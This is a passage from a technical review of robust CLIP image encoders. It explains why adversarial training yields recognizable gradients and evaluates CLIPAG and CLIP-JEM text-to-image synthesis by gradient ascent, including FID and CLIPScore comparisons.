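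They prove that this property is equivalent to having a gradient that lies along the manifold. If someone adds very weak random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the score changes by an average squared amount of $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. The off-manifold part of the noise accounts for $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f\|^2$ of this, where $\nabla_{\text{off}}f$ is the part of the gradient that points away from the manifold. So the off-manifold share of the model's response is

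$$\frac{\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f\|^2}{\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2}=\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

If 5% of the model's response to noise comes from off-manifold changes, then 5% of the gradient's squared length comes from its off-manifold component. The theorem describes the same quantity in two ways, so it does not by itself explain why robust training should lower that share. Attacks and noise during training can change the input in any direction, on or off the manifold.

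The explanation lies in the other half of the training objective, which rewards correct answers on photographs. All the photographs lie on the manifold, so a model needs to respond to some changes along it to tell dogs from cats. If the pressure for robustness reduces that response too far, the model makes more mistakes and the classification loss rises, which leads training to restore some of the response. The loss does not rise when the model stops responding to off-manifold changes, so nothing counteracts the pressure for robustness there. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju present this as an informal argument and say they lack a rigorous proof.

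They do prove a related result about an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of each class. Its gradient is zero on parts of the image that carry no information about the class, such as an unrelated background. They call the remaining parts the signal, and hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when the gradients lie on this signal.

They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods, including gradient penalties, smoothing and adversarial training, at many strengths. They estimated the directions along the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. As the strength increased, the classifiers at first responded less to off-manifold changes, while their response to changes along the manifold stayed about the same. At even higher strengths, the response along the manifold fell too, and accuracy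 dropped steeply.

They compared the gradients with an independent estimate from a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates which small changes would make a noisy picture more like a real one. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the resemblance peaked at intermediate strengths, where the classifiers were still accurate. On full-size ImageNet, they used ready-made robust models, and the resemblance only increased with robustness. The evidence that excessive robustness is harmful therefore comes from small images, and they measured the resemblance with a neural network rather than human judges. TeCoA4 ranks low for gradient structure among the CLIP encoders, but this is weak support at best because its architecture could explain the low rank.

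In another experiment, they added the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits as a distraction unrelated to the label. An ordinary classifier responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one.

With CLIP, what counts as signal depends on the text. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the grass is background for "a dog" but the subject for "a green lawn". Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju warn that separating signal from background may be impossible for classifiers with many diverse classes, and CLIP accepts any text. If their hypothesis, which they tested only on classifiers, extends to CLIP, the gradients for these two texts should concentrate on different parts of the photograph.

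### Training for recognizable gradients directly

All these explanations go from robustness to gradients. Ganz and colleagues tried the opposite direction: they trained classifiers to have recognizable gradients, without using any attacked or noisy images, and then measured how robust they were. Their loss adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{t}\left[1-\cos\left(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\right)\right]$$

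Here $f_t$ is the score of class $t$, and $g(x,t)$ is a target gradient showing how image $x$ should change to look more like that class. Nobody knows the correct target, so Ganz and colleagues tried several. The simple ones, $g=r-x$, point from $x$ towards another image $r$, which is an arbitrary example of the class, the average of all its examples, or the example closest to $x$.

A more principled target comes from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable, either as a picture of a given class or as a picture of any kind. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives the change that makes the picture more likely to belong to that class.

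The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2, 0.5 | L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one example | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients towards the closest example | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
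| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Every target made the classifier far more robust than ordinary training did, but lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 15 points. With the diffusion targets, increasing $\lambda$ made the changes towards a class look more like that class and raised accuracy under the L2 attack from 22.5% at $\lambda=0.1$ to 48.3% at 0.5 and 55.4% at 2. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets reached 66.0% under the L2 attack, compared with 46.0% for adversarial training with an L2 budget.

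The simple targets raise a doubt about what causes the robustness. If a classifier's gradients pointed exactly from the image to one fixed picture per class, with matching lengths, each score would measure the distance to that picture. The difference between two classes' gradients would be

$$(r_1-x)-(r_2-x)=r_1-r_2$$

which is the same for every image. A classifier like this changes its answer smoothly, and smoothness alone could make it harder to attack, whether or not a person could recognize anything in $r_1$ and $r_2$. Training towards smooth but meaningless target pictures would help to separate the two effects.

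Results for a vision transformer, the architecture of most CLIP image encoders, suggest that the quality of the target gradients matters. With the simple targets, robust accuracy was 14% to 15% under the L2 attack and about 0.2% under the L∞ attack. With the diffusion targets, the figures were 57.8% and 22.9%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training. All of these models are classifiers for 10 or 100 classes, whereas a version for CLIP would need target gradients for free text.

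### How many images does a model accept?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because a model confidently assigns far more images to a concept than people would. They call this gap "exponential misalignment" because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

To measure the gap, they collect images that a model accepts. For a classifier, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the model is at least 90% confident in the chosen class, or 80% on ImageNet. For CLIP, they stop at a cosine similarity of 0.6. They repeat this from many starting points and calculate how much the resulting images vary in each direction. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal direction, the effective dimension, known as the participation ratio, is

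$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 20. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 100 others have a variance of 1 each, $d$ is only about 4, because the first direction accounts for half of the variation.

The figures of more than 135,000 dimensions for original CLIP and about 20 for photographs are participation ratios. A different estimate, based on each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 3,450 dimensions for CLIP and about 45 for photographs. The size of the gap differs between the two methods, but it is very large in both.

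A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost every possible image. Salvatore and colleagues show this with an ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions, where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The missing dimensions alone add an average of

$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

to the squared distance between a random image and the ellipsoid. For pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, $D$ is 3,072. This part of the squared distance is about 509 if the ellipsoid has 20 dimensions, nearly as much as the 512 between two random images, but only 2 if it has 3,060.

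This would explain why gradient ascent on the original CLIP ends in noise. Gradient ascent starts from a random image and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the score fastest. Every starting image has high-scoring images close by, so a small change is enough to reach one, and the result still looks like the starting noise. If high-scoring images were rare and far away, gradient ascent would have to change the image much more to reach one.

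Robust classifiers fit this account. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy went with a lower effective dimension and a greater distance from random noise. The dimension fell from about 3,060 for a standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, still far above the 10 or so for real photographs. Robust ImageNet classifiers showed the same trend.

Most of the images remained unrecognizable. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had effective dimensions between 1,397 and 3,016, and none of its images resembled their class. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, people could recognize the horse, dog and deer, whose sets had dimensions of 140, 133 and 80, the three lowest of its ten classes. All ten classes share the same network, so a model's overall robustness does not determine whether its gradients lead to a recognizable picture of a particular class.

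However, the dimension and the distance are not independent evidence. If ascent barely changes the starting noise, the final images vary in as many directions as the noise did, so a short distance almost guarantees a high effective dimension. A low dimension doesn't guarantee recognizable images, since a set could consist of minor variations on one meaningless pattern. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance. Robust networks did produce images with more coarse structure and less fine grain, which made them more natural in that respect. This smoothness may partly explain why people recognize the images, although Feather and colleagues' experiment with a smoothness penalty suggests that it isn't the whole explanation.

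Salvatore and colleagues measured original CLIP and robust classifiers, but no robust CLIP encoder. A similarity threshold of 0.6 may be too high for such an encoder, since TeCoA and FARE reached lower similarities than original CLIP in Yang and Zhou's test. A fair comparison would need a threshold suited to each encoder.

### Can the gradient change while the predictions stay the same?

Explanations that connect gradients to a model's behaviour face a technical objection from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A classifier turns its scores $s_i(x)$ into probabilities with the softmax function, and adding the same quantity $h(x)$ to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

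$$\frac{e^{s_i(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)+h(x)}}=\frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}$$

But the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla h(x)$, which can be anything. If $h(x)=q\cdot x$, where $q$ is a picture of a teapot, a teapot appears in the gradient of every class score, but the classifier still gives the same answers, so its accuracy and robust accuracy don't change.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that these gradients carry information about something other than the decision. They treat each class score as an implicit estimate of how probable an image is within that class. The gradients became more structured when they trained classifiers to make this estimate fit real images better, and less structured when they made the fit worse. On this view, robust training could improve gradients by improving the estimate, and it makes sense to compare gradients with a diffusion model.

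The objection partly applies to CLIP. Its zero-shot classifier uses a softmax over the listed texts, so adding the same amount to all their similarities would not change its predictions. However, all the similarities come from one image embedding, which constrains the values they can take together. For ViT-B/32, the similarities to 512 texts with linearly independent embeddings fully determine the direction of the image embedding. Two encoders that give the same similarities to those texts for every image must therefore have the same gradient for every possible text.

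Two encoders that match only in their predictions can differ more in their embeddings. With two candidate texts, many directions in the embedding space raise both similarities equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. With 1,000 class names, it is generally impossible to raise all the similarities by exactly the same amount, but they can be raised approximately equally because text embeddings lie together in one region.

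CLIPAG's loss, as written, depends on the similarity itself, and FARE's depends on the whole embedding. TeCoA's loss uses a softmax over class names, so it does little to constrain changes that raise all the similarities together. The gradient for a single prompt could therefore contain a large component, shared across prompts, that TeCoA's training never corrected. Croce and colleagues still got recognizable pictures by optimizing images to increase TeCoA's similarity to a single text, so any such component did not make the pictures unrecognizable.

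Subtracting the gradients of two texts on the same image removes the shared component:

$$\nabla_x\left[S(x,\text{"a dog"})-S(x,\text{"a teapot"})\right]$$

Structural Gradient Alignment avoids the problem similarly, because it uses the gradient of a classification loss. The CLIPAG figure shows gradients for single texts, so the shapes in it may include a component common to all texts.

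## Can gradient ascent on a prompt make an image without a generator?

Recognizable gradients can make a picture only if they stay recognizable over many steps. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, showed that gradients towards a class label can do this. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on ImageNet and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the photographs of each class. To make a picture of a house finch, they drew a blurry sample from that class's Gaussian and took 60 gradient steps towards the label, with an L2 limit of 40 on the total change. The pictures got an Inception Score of 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, but their FID was much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. They explained the mismatch by saying that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples. Such examples tend to affect other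 networks too, so they make the Inception classifier very confident, which raises the Inception Score.

### CLIPAG's procedure

With CLIPAG, Ganz and Elad replaced the class label with a text prompt. As preparation, they shrank the photographs of Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, to 16 by 16 pixels and fitted a Gaussian mixture model to them, with one Gaussian per class. The procedure then makes a picture as follows:

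1. Draw the same number of candidates from each of the 200 Gaussians, enlarge them to 224 by 224 pixels, and start from the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the prompt.
2. Make several copies of the current picture and change each at random, by cropping it and applying DiffAugment, a set of alterations to colour and position that also cuts out patches.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each copy's CLIPAG embedding and the prompt's embedding, and calculate the gradient of the average with respect to the pixels of the picture.
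4. Update the pixels to raise the similarity.
5. Repeat from the second step, for 1,000 updates in all.

CLIPAG's weights stay fixed throughout. Similarity is the only objective, without the extra penalties for noise that many CLIP art programs use.

The copies matter because of how their gradients combine. If $A_b$ is the random change applied to copy $b$, and $J_b$ is its Jacobian, the gradient for $B$ copies is

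$$\nabla_x\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}S(A_b(x),t)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}J_b^\top\,\nabla S(A_b(x),t)$$

If a copy is shifted ten pixels to the right, multiplying by $J_b^\top$ shifts its gradient ten pixels back to the left, so the gradients line up with the original picture before the program averages them. Averaging keeps shapes that appear in every copy's gradient at full strength and shrinks unrelated noise by a factor of $\sqrt{B}$. Croce and colleagues followed this set-up with 32 copies, which would reduce such noise by a factor of about 5.7. One picture then takes 32,000 forward and backward passes through the image encoder.

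Ganz and Elad show three stages of the process for the caption "The tower in town has a clock displayed on it". The starting image is a blur of coloured blobs. Most of the large features are in place by the intermediate stage, and later updates mainly add fine detail. The words "town" and "tower" appear as lettering in the result.

### Results on MS-COCO

Ganz and Elad used CLIPAG to generate 30,000 pictures from MS-COCO captions and compared its scores with published scores for text-to-image generators. StackGAN and AttnGAN were trained on MS-COCO, but DALL-E, GLIDE and CLIPAG were not.

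| Method | Parameters | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackGAN | – | 8.5 | 74.1 | – |
| AttnGAN | 230 million | 23.3 | 35.5 | 27.7 |
| CogView | 4 billion | 18.2 | 27.1 | 33.2 |
| DALL-E | 12 billion | 17.9 | 27.5 | – |
| GLIDE | 5 billion | – | 12.2 | – |
| CLIPAG | 150 million | 18.7 | 42.3 | 34.7 |

Ganz and Elad list GLIDE at 6 billion parameters, but *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a total of 5 billion, with 3.5 billion in the main network and 1.5 billion in a second network that enlarges its pictures. CLIPAG's 150 million parameters include the text encoder, which has to run only once per prompt.

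CLIPAG ranks very differently on the three scores. It has the highest CLIPScore in the table and a slightly higher Inception Score than DALL-E, but its FID is worse than that of every generator except StackGAN. AttnGAN, a 2018 model much smaller than DALL-E, beats CLIPAG on both FID and Inception Score. Santurkar and colleagues also found a respectable Inception Score with a poor FID, and their explanation may apply here.

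Ganz and Elad suspect that the FID is poor because CLIPAG tends to make colourful, artistic pictures, while MS-COCO consists of everyday photographs. They suggest that better prompts might help. Separately, they show that putting "oil painting of", "a pencil drawing of", "a graffiti of" or "a childish cartoon of" in front of a prompt strongly changes the style, but all four prefixes lead away from photographs. Recomputing the FID with "a photograph of" in front of every caption would have tested their explanation directly.

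CLIPAG acknowledged in 2023 that its pictures did not rival those of the best generators, and the gap has since become enormous. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, September 2026) reported a test in which 13 production professionals ranked pictures from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 above photographs overall, although direct comparisons showed no statistically clear advantage. The test is weak evidence for the exact ranking because it comes from Everypixel, a company that offers image generation itself. But *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also reports that generated pictures are increasingly hard to tell from real ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's models make 4 billion images a week. The fastest of these models can make a low-quality picture in about six seconds. CLIPAG's procedure is no longer of interest as a practical way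 to make pictures, but it is still of interest for what it reveals about gradients.

### Where the pictures go wrong

CLIPAG often produces cartoon-like images when a photograph would fit the prompt equally well. Ganz and Elad suspect that words such as "magical" encourage this, but they did not test it by removing those words from the prompts.

CLIPAG's pictures also sometimes contain words from the prompt. Besides "town" and "tower", Ganz and Elad show lettering that resembles "fiesta" in a picture of a fiesta with dancing and traditional costumes. Many of the web images CLIP learned from contain writing that also appears in their captions, so lettering can raise the similarity between a picture and its prompt even when the picture doesn't show the thing described.

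Adversarial fine-tuning gives the encoder little reason to ignore such lettering. Suppose the strokes of a letter cover 200 pixels and change all three colour values of each by 0.5. The change has an L2 length of

$$0.5\times\sqrt{600}\approx12.2$$

This is about eight times CLIPAG's training budget of 1.5, so a training attack could draw the same letter only very faintly. Training on small perturbations suppresses shortcuts that people can barely see, but not ones as visible as a word written across a picture.

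Some pictures do not match their captions. Ganz and Elad show four such failures, whose captions describe an old woman on a bench raising her hand, two chefs cooking while a colleague uses a phone, a bathroom with a shower and a sink, and a kitchen counter next to an oven. These are ordinary scenes, and the bathroom caption names only two objects. Many of the prompts in their showcase instead describe atmospheric scenery, such as "A majestic waterfall cascading down a rocky cliff".

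A waterfall can look right even if the water and rocks are slightly misplaced, but a bathroom needs one sink and one shower in a sensible arrangement. CLIPAG's procedure may also discourage such an arrangement because it compares every random crop with the whole caption, so a picture scores higher if a crop that misses the first sink contains a second. This could plausibly explain the failures, but Ganz and Elad did not investigate the cause or count how often the failures occur.

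They also generated six images for each of two prompts to show how much the results vary. The images differ because the candidates for the starting image and the changes to the copies are random. Twelve images are too few to show whether the procedure covers the range of scenes that fit a caption.

### Other encoders and budgets

Ganz and Elad ran the same procedure with the four encoders from their shorter training runs, all of which gave satisfactory pictures. Comparing the results by eye, they noticed some differences:

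- **Patch size.** With an L∞ budget of 2/255, ViT-B/16 produced more visual artifacts than ViT-B/32. Its patches are 16 pixels wide instead of 32, and Ganz and Elad suspect that smaller patches encourage fine-grained changes.
- **Type of network.** ConvNeXt-B, trained with the same budget, gave much more saturated colours than the vision transformers.
- **Budget.** ViT-B/32 gave similar pictures with an L∞ budget of 2/255 and an L2 budget of 1.5, although the L∞ budget allows a total change of up to about 3.0 in L2 length, twice the other limit.

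The effect therefore does not depend on one architecture or one type of budget, but the ranking of the encoders is much less certain. The comparison uses five prompts, all for scenery or buildings, and includes no FID or ratings by other people, so it cannot show which encoder would do best on the kinds of captions that CLIPAG failed to follow.

### What "generator-free" means

CLIPAG's procedure uses no neural network trained to output images, but it does use other information about what images look like, starting with the Gaussian mixture. A Gaussian mixture is a generative model in the statistical sense, since one can fit it to data and draw new samples from it. Each sample here has only 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and after enlargement each value covers a block of 14 by 14 pixels. The mixture can therefore supply a rough layout of colours, such as blue above green, but not details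 such as eyes, windows or leaves.

Santurkar and colleagues gave their classifier a more informative starting image than CLIPAG uses. They fitted their ImageNet Gaussians to photographs shrunk to a quarter of the full width and height, which leaves 9,408 colour values, about 12 times as many as in CLIPAG's starting images. Their starting image also came from the correct class, whereas CLIPAG's procedure chooses one by comparing candidates with the text.

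Ganz and Elad also got recognizable pictures from CLIPAG when they started from random Gaussian noise instead of the mixture, for prompts such as a wire sculpture of a ballet dancer. They show only a few examples, mostly artistic, and report no FID for pictures that started from noise, so we don't know how much the mixture contributes to realism.

The augmentations have no learned weights, but they add a different kind of knowledge, the assumption that a picture should still fit its caption after cropping, shifting or colour changes. CLIPAG depends heavily on them. When Ganz and Elad later retrained it with a larger encoder, removing the augmentations worsened the FID from 47.6 to 82.0.

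Most of the knowledge is in the encoder itself, which learned from about 2 billion image–caption pairs before adversarial fine-tuning. But knowing how well an image fits a text is different from knowing how plausible the image is. Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$\log p(x\mid t)=\log p(x)+\log p(t\mid x)-\log p(t)$$

Here $p(x\mid t)$ is the probability of image $x$ given text $t$. The term $\log p(x)$ measures how plausible the image is regardless of the text, and $\log p(t\mid x)$ measures how well the text describes it. The last term does not depend on the image. A text-to-image generator learns to produce images that are probable given the text, so it has to account for the first two terms. CLIP's contrastive training teaches it to match images with texts, which mainly concerns the second term.

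CLIPAG's similarity score therefore has no explicit term for plausibility, so gradient ascent on it need not stop at a plausible picture. If a scene with exaggerated colours and three clock faces matches "a clock tower" better than an ordinary photograph does, the procedure will move towards that scene. Only the starting image, the augmentations and what the robust encoder has learned about natural images counter this. The lack of a plausibility term could explain why CLIPAG favours cartoons, which often exaggerate a subject's defining features.

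Gradient ascent also searches for an image with a high score, while a generator draws samples. A good generator produces typical pictures often and unusual ones occasionally. Starting CLIPAG from different images gives different results, but nothing makes typical and unusual pictures appear as often as they do among real photographs. FID penalizes this mismatch even if each picture looks fine.

### Why CLIPScore is a weak judge here

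The CLIPScore in the MS-COCO table is 100 times the cosine similarity, so CLIPAG's 34.7 means a similarity of 0.347. The procedure directly raises this kind of similarity. A different CLIP model does the scoring, but it was trained on the same task with similar data, and features that raise one model's score often raise the other's.

Ganz and Elad also optimized pixels directly for the 100 MS-COCO captions from their VQGAN+CLIP test and used the same ViT-H/14 judge. The average score was 36.8, which is 2.5 points higher than VQGAN+CLIP reached with CLIPAG as its guide. They present this as an advantage over using a generator. Yet a higher score is what one would expect from removing the generator, whether or not the pictures improve. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all images and $\mathcal{G}$ the smaller set that the generator can produce. Then

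$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}S(x,t)\;\ge\;\max_{x\in\mathcal{G}}S(x,t)$$

Setting pixels freely can produce every image the generator can make, plus a vast number that it cannot. The best possible score under the guide is therefore at least as high without the generator, though real optimizers may fall short of it, and the judge is a separate network from the guide. Still, the extra 2.5 points could come from greater freedom to satisfy CLIP models rather than from better pictures.

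An experiment by Nichol and colleagues shows that using a different CLIP model as judge does not solve the problem. They steered the same diffusion model towards captions with CLIP guidance, which follows the gradient of a CLIP similarity, and separately with classifier-free guidance, which compares the generator's own predictions with and without the caption. At a similar FID, CLIP guidance scored much higher than classifier-free guidance under a separate CLIP model with a different architecture from the guide. They suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the judge, so they asked people to compare the pictures.

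People preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance. The reported ratings imply that they would choose the classifier-free picture about 71% of the time for realism and 62% of the time for agreement with the caption. They still thought pictures made with CLIP guidance matched their captions better than those made with no guidance. The CLIP scores also showed this improvement, but they incorrectly ranked CLIP guidance above classifier-free guidance for caption match.

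More recently, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (*FASTER*, 2026) tried to add sunglasses to a picture by raising its CLIP similarity to the request. The similarity rose from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A different objective, which used the predictions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, added visible sunglasses but reached a similarity of only 0.271, so CLIPScore would rank this result below the one without sunglasses.

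For this reason, Zhou and colleagues also report scores that their method did not optimize. On 300 edits of faces, it had by far the highest CLIP similarity of seven methods. One model trained to predict human preferences also ranked it first, but another ranked it second to last, so the high CLIP similarity does not settle which edits are best.

Small changes that leave an image's content intact can expose some inflated scores. *FoCLIP* (2025), which optimized images to fool CLIP, found that converting them to greyscale reduced their CLIPScore by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the original images. CLIPAG's pictures might pass this test more easily, because the augmentations already include colour changes. A stable score would still not rule out the shortcut of writing the caption into the picture, since the letters remain legible in grey.

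Ganz and Elad reported no human ratings of these pictures. Of their three automatic scores, FID is the least tied to what the procedure optimized, and it is also CLIPAG's worst.

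## Does training CLIP as an energy model make the images realistic?

CLIPAG's similarity score doesn't account for how plausible an image is, which may be why its pictures tend to look cartoonish. CLIP-JEM, which Ganz and Elad introduced in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, keeps CLIPAG's adversarial fine-tuning and adds training that lowers the score of images that don't look real. Its pictures have a much better FID than CLIPAG's, and it generates them without multiview augmentation.

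### Energy-based models

An energy-based model gives every image $x$ a number, its energy $E(x)$, and treats images with low energy as probable:

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to one. Nobody can calculate it, but it isn't needed to compare two images. If one image's energy is 1 lower than another's, it is $e\approx2.7$ times as probable.

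Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of "negative" images, which are samples from the current model. To generate negatives, the program starts from noise and takes gradient steps towards lower energy. The usual method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds random noise at each step so that the samples vary instead of always ending at the nearest energy minimum.

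A joint energy model (JEM), an idea from 2019, takes its energy from an ordinary classifier. If $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's raw score for class $y$, the joint energy is $E(x,y)=-f_y(x)$, and the probability of an image together with its label splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

The first part is the usual classification objective, and the second is the plausibility term that CLIPAG lacks.

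JEMs are hard to train. The original JEM takes about 20 SGLD steps for each weight update, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), and keeps a replay buffer, a store of earlier samples that later updates continue to refine. Training can still become unstable or diverge, and before CLIP-JEM the method worked mainly on small images such as those in CIFAR.

### One training step of CLIP-JEM

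CLIP accepts any text, so Ganz and Elad replaced the class score with the cosine similarity between image and text:

$$E(x,t)=-\cos(f(x),g(t))$$

Lower energy means higher similarity, so making a picture is still gradient ascent on CLIP's score.

This formula can't be taken literally as a probability model. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the best match for a text would be at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times as probable as the worst. Noise images vastly outnumber photographs, so nearly every sample from this distribution would be noise. In practice, the model is trained with a contrastive loss, which magnifies small differences in similarity.

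Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and captions from DataComp, a web dataset.
2. Attack the real images with 5 PGD steps, and compute CLIP's contrastive loss on the attacked images, as in CLIPAG. The budget is 3.0, which only makes sense as an L2 length and is twice CLIPAG's.
3. For some of the captions, start from an image of uniform random noise and take 50 gradient steps to make it match the caption. These are the negatives.
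4. Compare every caption with all the real and generated images together. The loss is low when each caption's own photograph scores higher than everything else.
5. Add one tenth of this energy loss to the adversarial loss, and update the image encoder. The text encoder stays frozen.

For $N$ captions $t_k$ with photographs $x_k$ and generated images $\tilde x_k$, the caption side of the energy loss is

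$$L_{\text{energy}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\log\frac{e^{S(x_k,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S(x_j,t_k)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{S(\tilde x_j,t_k)/\tau}}$$

Suppose the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, the photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its caption, and the generated image has a similarity of 0.35. The photograph gets a probability of less than 1%, so the update raises its similarity and lowers the generated image's.

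A replay buffer would be useless here because hardly any caption appears twice. Without one, SGLD would need hundreds of steps for each negative. Ganz and Elad instead used AdamW, an optimizer that normally trains network weights and adapts its step size as it goes. They also replaced SGLD's noise with a small random disturbance $\epsilon$ of the image just before each gradient calculation. To a first approximation, this changes the gradient by

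$$\nabla E(x+\epsilon)-\nabla E(x)\approx H\epsilon$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. Unlike SGLD's noise, this randomness almost disappears wherever the gradient changes slowly. CLIP-JEM's procedure is therefore closer to a search for the best-scoring image than to proper sampling.

Generating negatives takes a large share of the computation. For the ConvNeXt-Large encoder, Ganz and Elad list 128 real images and 16 generated ones per batch, which means 640 passes for the attacks and 800 for the negatives. They trained each model for 20,000 steps on eight A40 GPUs, and the largest model took ten days.

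### Which failure each loss removes

The energy loss lowers the score of poor images that CLIP would otherwise rate highly. The adversarial loss stops tiny changes from lowering the score of good images.

A standard result about contrastive losses shows why the negatives matter. If the wrong images for a caption come from a distribution $q(x)$, an ideal model with unrestricted scores would learn

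$$\frac{S(x,t)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(x\mid t)}{q(x)}+c(t)$$

where $c(t)$ doesn't depend on the image. In CLIP's original training, the wrong images are photographs that belong to other captions, so $q(x)=p(x)$. By Bayes' rule, the score then equals $\log p(t\mid x)$ plus a constant for each text, which measures only how well the text fits. Training says nothing about images that never occur among photographs.

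Now suppose that half of the wrong images are generated, and that garish towers with three clock faces are 1,000 times as common among them as among photographs. For a picture of such a tower, $q(x)$ rises to about 500 times its previous value, and the ideal score drops by $\tau\log 500\approx0.06$. That drop would often put the picture's score below that of an ordinary photograph of a clock tower.

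The adversarial loss can't train the encoder on much of the path from noise to a realistic image, because its attacks stay close to real photographs. At 224 by 224 pixels, an image of uniform noise typically has an L2 distance of at least 112 from any photograph, nearly 40 times the attack budget.

Ganz and Elad tested each loss alone and both together in runs of at most 1,000 steps, and compared the resulting images for 16 MS-COCO captions. The energy loss alone produced nothing meaningful. The adversarial loss alone produced recognizable but unrealistic images, and the two together produced the best ones. Longer training might have helped the energy-only model, so the test shows that adversarial training gives a much faster start, but not whether it is necessary.

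### The controlled comparison

To measure what the energy loss adds, Ganz and Elad trained a ConvNeXt-Large encoder, CLIPAG, with the same settings but without that loss. They generated 30,000 pictures from MS-COCO captions. CLIP-JEM's pictures start from uniform noise and take 50 steps, without a Gaussian mixture or altered copies.

| Model | Image encoder | Parameters in image encoder | Augmentation | FID | CLIPScore |
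|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, retrained | ConvNeXt-Large | 200 million | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG, retrained | ConvNeXt-Large | 200 million | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM | ViT-B/32 | 88 million | No | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM | ConvNeXt-Base | 88 million | No | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| CLIP-JEM | ConvNeXt-Large | 200 million | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM | ConvNeXt-XXL | 846 million | No | 23.4 | 33.5 |

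On ConvNeXt-Large without augmentation, the energy loss cut the FID from 82.0 to 26.7. This is the clearest evidence that training the encoder against the bad images it generates makes its later images more realistic.

CLIP-JEM's lead over CLIPAG with augmentation is less certain. The retrained CLIPAG has a larger encoder than the original but a worse FID (47.6 against 42.3). The original had different training data, far larger batches and a better starting image, so the retrained version may understate how well CLIPAG can perform. CLIP-JEM leads the retrained version by about 21 points and the original by about 16.

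The vision transformer did badly, with an FID of 68.3. That is 33.5 points worse than ConvNeXt-Base, which has the same number of parameters, and also worse than the original CLIPAG, which used augmentation on the same transformer architecture. Ganz and Elad suspect that convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that suit images better, and they saw a grid from the transformer's patches in the images it generated. But the ViT started from OpenAI's weights and the ConvNeXts from models trained on LAION-2B, so the difference in pretraining may also have contributed.

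CLIPScore gives a very different ranking. The ViT has the highest CLIPScore of all these models but the second-worst FID. CLIPScore was computed with a ViT-B/32, so the encoder that guided the pictures had the same architecture as the one that scored them. On ConvNeXt-Large, CLIPAG with augmentation also has a higher CLIPScore than CLIP-JEM. Ganz and Elad attribute this to augmentation, which they say produces unrealistic pictures that match the text very closely.

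Larger encoders help, but with diminishing returns. Going from Large to XXL quadruples the parameters and improves the FID by 3.3 points. The XXL model is about level with an early latent diffusion model, which scored 23.3 without guidance and 12.6 with it. GigaGAN, a text-to-image generator from 2023, reached 9.1. CLIP-JEM's pictures are much more realistic than CLIPAG's, but they were well behind those of the best generators when CLIP-JEM appeared. Making one picture with the XXL encoder takes 4.5 seconds on an A40 GPU.

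### Prompts with several objects

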